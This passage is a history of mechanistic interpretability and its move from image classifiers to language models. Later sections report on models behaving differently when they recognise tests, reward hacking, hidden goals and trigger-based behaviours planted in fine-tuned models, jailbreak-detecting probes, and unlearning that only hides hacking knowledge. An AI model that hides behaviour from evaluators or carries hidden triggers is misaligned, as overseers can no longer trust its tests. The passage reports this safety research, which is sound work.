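Here $W_E$ turns each token into a list of numbers, and $W_U$ turns a list like that into a score for every possible next token. For head $h$, the table $A^h$ gives how much the head moves from each position to every other position, and $W_{OV}^h$ determines what it moves. The factor left of each $\otimes$ acts across positions, and the factor right of it acts on each token's numbers.

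In the first term, $\mathrm{Id}$ moves no information between positions. That path uses only the current token, so it can learn at most which token tends to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms covers one attention head, and researchers can study what the head copies separately from which positions it attends to.

With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The researchers found pairs that produce what they called induction heads. A head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in the second layer uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. After "ABABA", for example, it predicts "B".

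As with the curve circuit, researchers could read this algorithm from the weights, but they could do so without understanding any individual neurons.

### One author in common

Of the nine people credited on the Circuits thread, only Chris Olah is among the 25 credited on Anthropic's first transformer paper. The author lists therefore don't support the usual short account of this history, that the Clarity team left OpenAI for Anthropic. The other eight Circuits contributors are Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. The transformer paper's acknowledgments list Cammarata, Goh and Voss for their support and comments.

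Eight of the 25 authors, including Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Amanda Askell, had also co-written the paper that introduced GPT-3. In effect, one vision researcher had joined a group of language-model researchers, for whom language was the natural subject. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the founding siblings, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and at least nine others from OpenAI, so interpretability specialists were a small part of the group that left.

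The vision programme depended on very few people. In 2020 its public Slack channel had more than 300 members, but Olah counted only about 20 active participants and about ten researchers with circuits projects. A programme of that size could plausibly have stopped because it lost the person who led the team, co-wrote most of the articles and recruited outsiders.

Departures to Anthropic in 2021 can't fully explain the move, because people who didn't join Anthropic then also switched to language models. Cammarata later started OpenAI's own project on language-model neurons, which published its results in 2023. If departures had been the only cause, someone at OpenAI might have continued working on InceptionV1.

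### The end of Distill

Distill had been running since March 2017. According to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*, its editors-in-chief were Carter, Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan, two of whom also wrote for the Circuits thread. The editors acknowledged that social ties were common in a small community, and that the journal often needed independent acting editors to handle conflicts of interest (Distill, 2018).

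Distill (2021) announced the hiatus on July 2 in a notice drafted by Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. Their main reasons were that the volunteer editors were burnt out and that they no longer believed a journal was the right way to support this kind of work.

The editors' burnout came partly from the standards they had set. For some early articles, they spent more than 50 hours on diagrams, writing and structure, on top of their regular jobs. They were also mentoring authors whose work they might have to reject. When editors published their own articles, critics took it as a sign of corruption, so the journal turned down some editors' work that it thought valuable.

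Distill's founders had hoped that a journal would win academic credit for interactive articles. After four years, the editors concluded that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that the journal had not persuaded conservative ones. The editors expected most authors to publish on their own websites instead.

Distill's hiatus notice does not mention language models. It let existing threads continue, so the hiatus did not formally end the Circuits thread, whose page on Distill still says more articles are coming. The hiatus also cannot have caused Olah's move, because he had left OpenAI six months earlier.

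The loss of Distill may have made the vision programme harder to restart. Distill had provided the venue, the readers and the Slack channel where newcomers could ask for a small project. Vision research had no successor to it, whereas Anthropic's researchers started a self-published series on language models, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and kept Distill's practice of publishing comments and replications beside the articles.

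### The argument about risk

In the August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah argued that society would build larger and larger models regardless, and that these would be qualitatively different from smaller ones. For example, Olah said some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions when they could demonstrably give the right ones. Nobody could study this problem in a small model, which could barely produce coherent text.

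Olah also thought that researchers who only studied other people's models would always be behind, by an estimated one to three years. The delay might be six months to a year for a safety team inside a company that trains large models, but academic labs with a few GPUs were much further behind, and the gap was growing.

This is an argument for studying large models, whatever they are trained on. One of Olah's examples of safety research that needed a state-of-the-art model was the work on multimodal neurons in CLIP, which takes in images. Olah was also defending Anthropic's plan to train large models, which some listeners feared would speed up a dangerous race. The conclusion may be right, but Olah had an interest in it as a founder of Anthropic, which had just raised money to build such models.

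Four months later, Elhage and colleagues applied the argument to language models. They wrote that transformer language models were spreading into everyday use and were so open-ended that people kept discovering new abilities and problems years after training. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes can also fail, but it can do far fewer unexpected things. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

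This passage gave the motivation for the work on transformers, though testingthewaters quoted it in 2026 as the original motivation for interpretability. In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also hoped to improve safety, but by helping people inspect and correct a model's decisions, whatever the model's size.

The risk argument is also convincing because researchers who chose subjects for their tractability would not have moved to language models. Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Olah feared this difference in scale more than any other reason the approach might fail.

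### Neurons were worse in language models

Polysemantic neurons made vision work harder. In a 2020 talk, Olah asked how to remove them as a "barrier" to understanding a network completely, and Gorton noted in 2024 that researchers had recognised this limitation at the time. None of the eight articles that followed *Zoom In* was mainly about a particular circuit in the deep layers. The work may have stalled there, or the team may have started with the layers nearest the input and not got far beyond them.

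Nobody seems to have given the difficulty as a reason for leaving vision. In the interview, Olah raised it after the problem of scale, as a worry about neural networks in general. Olah wondered whether it might disappear in very large models, which would have been a mild reason to study them, but also saw why it might not, since a larger model has more neurons and also more things worth representing.

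Researchers who moved to language models still found neurons confusing. Elhage and colleagues reported in December 2021 that they had made much less progress with neurons than with attention heads. The neurons are in the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's weights and interact with many attention heads. The researchers therefore estimated that they could understand less than a third of such a model without understanding its MLP layers. Amodei recalls that a few neurons made sense immediately but most were an incoherent mixture, and that this blocked progress for a while.

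That obstacle therefore shaped the research after the move more than it caused the move. It led to the toy models of superposition and then to sparse autoencoders. In the meantime, the researchers could work on attention heads. Olah had already found in early experiments that reverse engineering a few simple circuits in language models seemed "quite easy", which must have been encouraging after years of work on InceptionV1, but the switch had begun by then.

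### How newcomers entered the field

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" was released with practice problems and one of the libraries used to display its results. A model with one or two layers is also small enough for a beginner to train and analyze.

Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda, a co-author of that paper, published a long list of starter projects, including the ones on curve detectors. Nanda collected the series on the forum LessWrong as *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It opens with a guide to getting started on transformers. Nanda also advertised the series in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, and began by polling the audience on how well they knew transformers. Most knew enough, so Nanda skipped the slide that explained them.

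Training programmes also brought people into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. They add that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had granted millions of dollars for this research.

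This helps explain how a specialism of about 20 active people grew into a field with its own workshops. It can't explain why Anthropic chose language models, because nearly all of it came after that choice.

Vision interpretability lacked the steady supply of mentors, money and problem lists that language-model research acquired after 2021. Tools alone don't explain the difference between vision and language, because vision had them first. By 2020 there were several open-source libraries for the circuits methods, a website where anyone could browse InceptionV1's neurons, and small projects for beginners who asked in the Slack channel. InceptionV1 is also small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

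Vision interpretability also attracted less interest from the people most likely to join the field. Before the 2021 interview, several 80,000 Hours listeners wrote in to ask whether the method would work on more important models than image classifiers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many newcomers came because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better would reduce it. For these people, the argument about risk and the ease of entry were both reasons to work on language models.

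### Two communities behind one word

When vision researchers moved to language models, computational linguists had already been studying the insides of these models since about 2016. They had looked for sentiment and syntax in single neurons and had often tested their findings by changing the neurons' activity. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track.

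Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how two groups worked on the same problem with so little contact. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for a classification. The term marked a real difference in method in vision, where saliency maps dominated interpretability, but a much smaller one in language research, where linguists already worked with neurons and internal representations.

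They also cite a count that shows how central vision still was before the move. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). One year's count doesn't show how quickly the balance changed. Measuring that would require sorting interpretability papers by year and by the kind of model they study.

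The newcomers mostly shared their work on forums, Slack and Discord until mid-2023. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Linguists who didn't read the forums missed this work, and the newcomers often overlooked the linguists' research. One example is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Linguists complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

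Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that by 2024, "mechanistic" often described who wrote a paper more than how they did the research. Many linguists had adopted the word themselves, partly because students and funders wanted it.

The linguists' workshop began two years before the Circuits thread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe associate the AI safety motive mainly with the newcomers. A later history, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), instead presents the linguists' community as a result of the early work on vision models and describes AI safety as the goal of both groups.

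### The image problems that Nanda passed on

Only one post in Nanda's series is about image models. Nanda opens it by warning that his expertise was in language models and that the section might contain errors. So the person introducing beginners to the vision programme's open questions had not worked on that programme.

The post lists about eighteen problems, more than half of which concern models other than InceptionV1. These include how well circuits methods work on ResNet, ConvNeXt and vision transformers, whether anyone can rigorously explain a circuit in CLIP, and whether image generators have neurons for particular artists' styles. Other problems, such as looking for rotated families of neurons in late layers or studying polysemantic neurons more closely, continue the Circuits thread directly.

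Several of the problems involve testing whether a technique from language models works on images. Examples include activation patching on InceptionV1 and the analysis of attention heads on the image side of CLIP. In 2021 Anthropic had adapted ideas from vision to language, and within about two years researchers were bringing methods from language models to vision.

The list of eighteen problems omits some of the questions from 2020, including whether two networks share a circuit, which internal features carry an adversarial change, and why a network's last layer has stripes. A newcomer who chose a project from the list would not have come across these questions.

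Other people eventually took up some of the listed problems. Cammarata's 2026 work covers two of them. Cammarata re-examined polysemantic neurons, and also saved copies of a network during training to study how confusing neurons grow, although the original problem was about when curve detectors appear.

### Vision research after 2021

Academic researchers never stopped studying the insides of vision models. The effort to describe neurons in words is older than the Circuits thread, since Network Dissection dates from 2017, and it has continued. Researchers have pursued several other questions from the InceptionV1 period as well:

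| Question | Work on vision models since the move |
|---|---|
| Do synthetic images help people understand neurons? | Zimmermann and colleagues (2021 and 2023), Geirhos and colleagues (2023), Görgün and colleagues (2025) |
| How accurate are descriptions of neurons? | Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) |
| Do learned directions reveal more than neurons? | Gorton (2024), Bozoukov (2025), *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) |
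| Do different models share neurons? | *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues (2026) |
| Does superposition cause adversarial examples? | Gorton and Lewis (2025), Stevinson and colleagues (2025) |

None of the lead authors named in the table had written for the Circuits thread. Some criticized its methods, and others brought tools from language-model research back to vision models, as Gorton did with sparse autoencoders.

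Most of this research is about features. Far less vision research followed up the Clarity team's more unusual work, which traced how the weights build one feature from others over several layers. Anthropic's researchers brought this approach with them and applied it to attention heads.

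## What the move cost and gained for alignment research

When researchers left vision models, alignment research may have lost some rigour, contact with research on adversarial attacks, a well-understood network to test new methods on, and a chance to correct the theory of superposition. Each of these is a real loss only if researchers could have done the neglected work with the tools they had, the result would have changed what they did next, and they couldn't have learned the same thing from language models.

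### A theory nobody rechecked

The most serious criticism follows from Cammarata's 2026 essay. Researchers stopped studying neurons because they believed in superposition, and the best-known evidence for it in real networks was the cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit. Both analyses now look mistaken, but nobody published a repeat of either for about six years. If somebody had, the field might have spent less time on sparse autoencoders.

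InceptionV1 was open to anyone, and the Clarity team had already used drawings, rotated photographs and weights to study its curve detectors. The same tests would have worked on neuron 4e:55. The circuit was harder to study, and Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace it, but researchers could cut a connection in 2020 to see what changed.

It is less clear that the two vision examples drove researchers away from neurons. Most of the studies Shone and Dunlap cite for the three objections to neurons are about language models. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's October 2023 announcement of its autoencoder results, mentions the cat-and-car neuron alongside a confusing neuron from Anthropic's own small language model.

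The idea of superposition also had an older source in language research. Tigges and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sanjeev Arora and others, which found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate meanings.

Correcting the vision examples in 2021 would therefore have left the confusing language-model neurons unexplained. Much of the change of mind in 2026 came from looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In 2022, Geva and colleagues had already interpreted neurons by the words they promote, so a correction in vision might have drawn more people to that approach. It might also have made neurons a standard comparison for autoencoders. In November 2025, two years after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Arora and colleagues showed that neurons work about as well as autoencoders for tracing circuits.

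### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

How much the field lost this way depends on how useful the autoencoders turned out to be. An early worry was how much their copies of a layer's activity leave out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

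The usual scores hid this because they compared the damage with that of deleting the layer's activity altogether, which is enormous. Suppose the loss $L$ falls with training computation $C$ as $L\propto C^{-0.05}$, roughly the rate in early studies of how models improve with scale. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.25 with the autoencoder's copy and 10 with the activity deleted, the usual score and the equivalent reduction in computation are

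$$\frac{10-2.25}{10-2.0}\approx0.97,\qquad \Big(\frac{2.25}{2.0}\Big)^{1/0.05}\approx10.5$$

So a copy that recovers 97% of the loss can undo the benefit of nine tenths of the training.

An imperfect copy can still be useful, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions that get round a model's safety training. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each entry of the activations $h$ from labelled examples. The team compared it with sparse probes, which use only a few entries of an autoencoder's list $z$. They expected a sparse probe to pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data, and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

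They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to the language model Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something harmless, such as putting the text in capitals. The linear probe was almost perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder direction did worse. Probes that used five or more autoencoder directions were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but transferred less well to new ones, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the linear probe.

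The autoencoders revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this flaw, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods also matched autoencoders at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline, although they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

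Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that DeepMind's experiment tested the wrong thing. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better sparse probe. And when a simple method matches an autoencoder, the task may never have needed interpretability. Marks sees most of interpretability's value in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. A person can find the autoencoder's gender features and remove them without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well in this case.

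The objection is a fair criticism of that one experiment, but DeepMind didn't base its decision on that experiment alone. Other groups had reported that autoencoders did poorly at making models forget knowledge and at steering them, though the steering result is still disputed. Chris Potts's page *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply whose title says that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

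DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority in March 2025. At the end of the year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a broader change in the team's approach. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what any given improvement would let them do. They now start with a measurable task connected to a safety goal and try simple methods first. They still consider autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but prefer a purpose-built data set when researchers already know what they want to study.

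The change extended beyond autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, still described the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation. By 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, considered the most ambitious version of that aim "probably dead", according to an interview summary by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to break models down completely. Its new focus is present-day safety work, partly because recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

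### A network for checking new methods

Autoencoders were hard to judge because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. If researchers had stayed with InceptionV1, they might have had something close to such a list, at least for early vision. They could have tested each new method there first by checking whether it recovered the known families and circuits.

This test was feasible as soon as sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, and Gorton ran it on the curve detectors a year later. Gorton's autoencoders found the known curve detectors and plausible new ones between them, so an earlier test would probably have added to the case for the method.

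A reference model can also mislead researchers if some of its labels are wrong. In 2023 researchers would have expected a good method to split neuron 4e:55 into a cat feature and a car feature. If Cammarata is right that the neuron detects V shapes, a method that correctly left it whole would have failed that test.

Language-model researchers have found partial substitutes. They can generate data from known features, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, or train a hidden behaviour into a model and test whether a method exposes it. In both cases, they know the answer because they put it there, but the resulting problem may be unlike anything ordinary training produces. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that results from toy models, tiny language models or models with planted behaviours carry over to the most advanced systems. The same doubt presumably applies to results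 from a 2014 image classifier.

The curve circuit is different because the network learned it without anyone planning it, and people then worked out much of the algorithm. Language models have a few comparable cases, such as induction heads, but no large catalogue like the one for early vision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists validating methods as an unsolved problem. For validation, the field's main loss from the move was a convenient place to find faults early.

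### Distance from adversarial robustness

In 2019 Distill brought interpretability and robustness researchers together to argue about the same experiments. After the move, most interpretability researchers studied models whose input is text, where an attacker can't make imperceptible changes to pixels. The 2025 papers by Gorton and Lewis and by Stevinson and colleagues took up a question about superposition and adversarial examples that "Toy Models of Superposition" had raised in 2022.

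The two fields never separated completely. Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student, was working on both when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. But nobody used the curve circuit to follow an adversarial change through InceptionV1, although the Clarity team had the tools by 2021.

It's uncertain whether the answer would have helped with language models, where the closest equivalent of an adversarial example is a jailbreak. Amodei has suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. DeepMind's harmful-intent probes are a step in that direction, but the unfamiliar jailbreaks used to test them came from people or programs trying to fool the language model, not the probe. The older work on vision matters here because an image classifier could be almost perfect on ordinary images and fail completely once an attacker targeted it.

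Researchers can test whether probes have the same weakness by attacking them in a language model, without going back to images. So neglecting robustness probably delayed useful work more than it prevented it. Still, with a detailed example from vision, researchers could have learned earlier that a readable internal signal may be easy to manipulate.

### Whether standards of evidence fell

Casper made the best-known case that interpretability research needed better evidence. *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023) opened a twelve-post series that judged the field by whether its tools help engineers solve practical problems. Casper also thought interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety worked on too few kinds of problem. In the interview with Filan, Casper discussed a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans (behaviours that a particular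 trigger sets off) planted in a network. The benchmark used an image classifier, so vision models were still useful for evaluating methods two years after the Circuits thread ended.

One reader welcomed the criticism of the safety community but thought techniques transfer better than the criticism implied. Causal tracing, for instance, restores parts of a model's original activity to see which parts matter, and the method is not specific to transformers.

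Later events mostly supported Casper. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that earlier successes with autoencoders each came from a detailed study of one example, with baselines of uneven quality. DeepMind's team acknowledged that Casper, among others, had made many of its points earlier.

The need for better evidence doesn't mean that standards fell when the field moved. The vision programme also relied heavily on its researchers' judgement, and on synthetic images that nobody tested on people until 2020. The blind ratings and shuffled-weight control in *Towards Monosemanticity* were stricter tests than most in the Circuits thread. The vision programme did have the advantage of Distill's published comments.

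One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to its emphasis on practical tests, arguing that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict what their theories would be good for. DeepMind's team agreed that some researchers should work this way but thought too many already did. They recommend exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then checking whether the resulting insight helps with a measurable task. The curve-detector project produced one of the most complete published explanations of a learned algorithm, but it would probably have failed that check because it took months and had no practical use in view.

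### What language models made possible

The strongest argument for the move is that researchers can't use an image classifier such as InceptionV1 to study how a model plans an answer or hides what it represents internally. The classifier only turns a picture into 1,000 scores, so it has no later step to prepare for and no conversation in which it could mislead anyone. Some other networks that take in images may plan, such as programs that play video games from the screen, but few of them can also explain themselves in words that might be false.

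Induction heads were the first useful result of the work on language models. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers found that these heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using information from earlier in a text. They had strong causal evidence that the heads contribute to this improvement in small models, but mostly correlations in large ones. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, so they are better evidence that networks share circuits than any finding from vision models.

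Attribution graphs followed in 2025. To make one, Anthropic's researchers replaced a language model's neurons with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones on a single prompt. In one case, features for "rabbit", a possible final word, were active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead, which is direct evidence of planning. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

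Researchers have also used these tools to look for behaviour a model conceals. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Autoencoders helped, but Marks has since noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the exercise is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it first seemed.

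Natural language autoencoders don't need the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description can be wrong. The researchers confirmed their main cases by other methods.

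A much simpler technique may have had the clearest effect on a safety decision. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction $v$ in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it:

$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate then rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which adds that autoencoder directions did no better. Similarly, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score, quickly enough to monitor it as it works.

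Steering and probing need far less understanding of a model than the Clarity team was aiming for. They became valuable because language models have problems that image classifiers lack, such as behaving differently when they are being tested. The move let researchers work on these problems, which they could not have done by fully explaining InceptionV1.

### Neurons as safety tools

If neurons were useful for this kind of work all along, the field lost more by spending years mainly on learned features. In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in this way. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so they treated it as a ready-made steering vector that turns on in certain contexts. They chose neurons based on the text that activates them, automatically generated descriptions of them, and the words they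 promote.

The neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering but usually did not match them at detecting harmful text, so anyone who already has a trained classifier has no reason to discard it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes audits of small modifications to language models. The researchers collected 68 modifications, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing what the modification did, for 174 audits per set.

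| Tools available to the auditor | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 40% |
| Output, and steering along the main direction that the modification changed | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

In one case, the modified model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the output. The auditor identified it all three times when given neuron readings. Shone and Dunlap think this works because further training reuses neurons whose roles are already settled, so a change in those neurons is a clue to what the model has learned.

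Steering accounted for 21 points of the 35-point improvement, before the auditor had any neuron readings. None of the three tool sets included a sparse autoencoder or natural language descriptions, so the audit doesn't show that neurons are better than either. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, although it had the training instructions to check them against. The method compares a modified model with its original, so it suits someone checking a model that another party has altered, but not someone looking for a behaviour the original already had.

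Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They gave 1,987 multiple-choice questions to 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget material about hacking. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But 14 of the 23 still assigned the highest probability to the full text of the correct answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

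The neurons helped show how the methods hid the knowledge. Some methods made text about hacking disrupt the model's calculations. In models trained with K-FADE or CUT, two such methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers that ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other methods left the answer intact through most of the layers and suppressed it near the end, by making neurons that are active on all text many times stronger. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

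Researchers can compare the answers' probabilities without examining neurons, and Deeb and Roger had already shown in 2024 that "forgotten" knowledge is recoverable. When they retrained models on some of the removed facts, accuracy on other removed facts returned to 88% of its original level. Examining the neurons shows how each method fails, which developers need to know to build one that works. Much of this analysis depends on the J-lens, a tool Anthropic released in July 2026 for reading what neurons contribute. Researchers in 2021 could not have run these audits in their current form, but they could have started on cruder versions.
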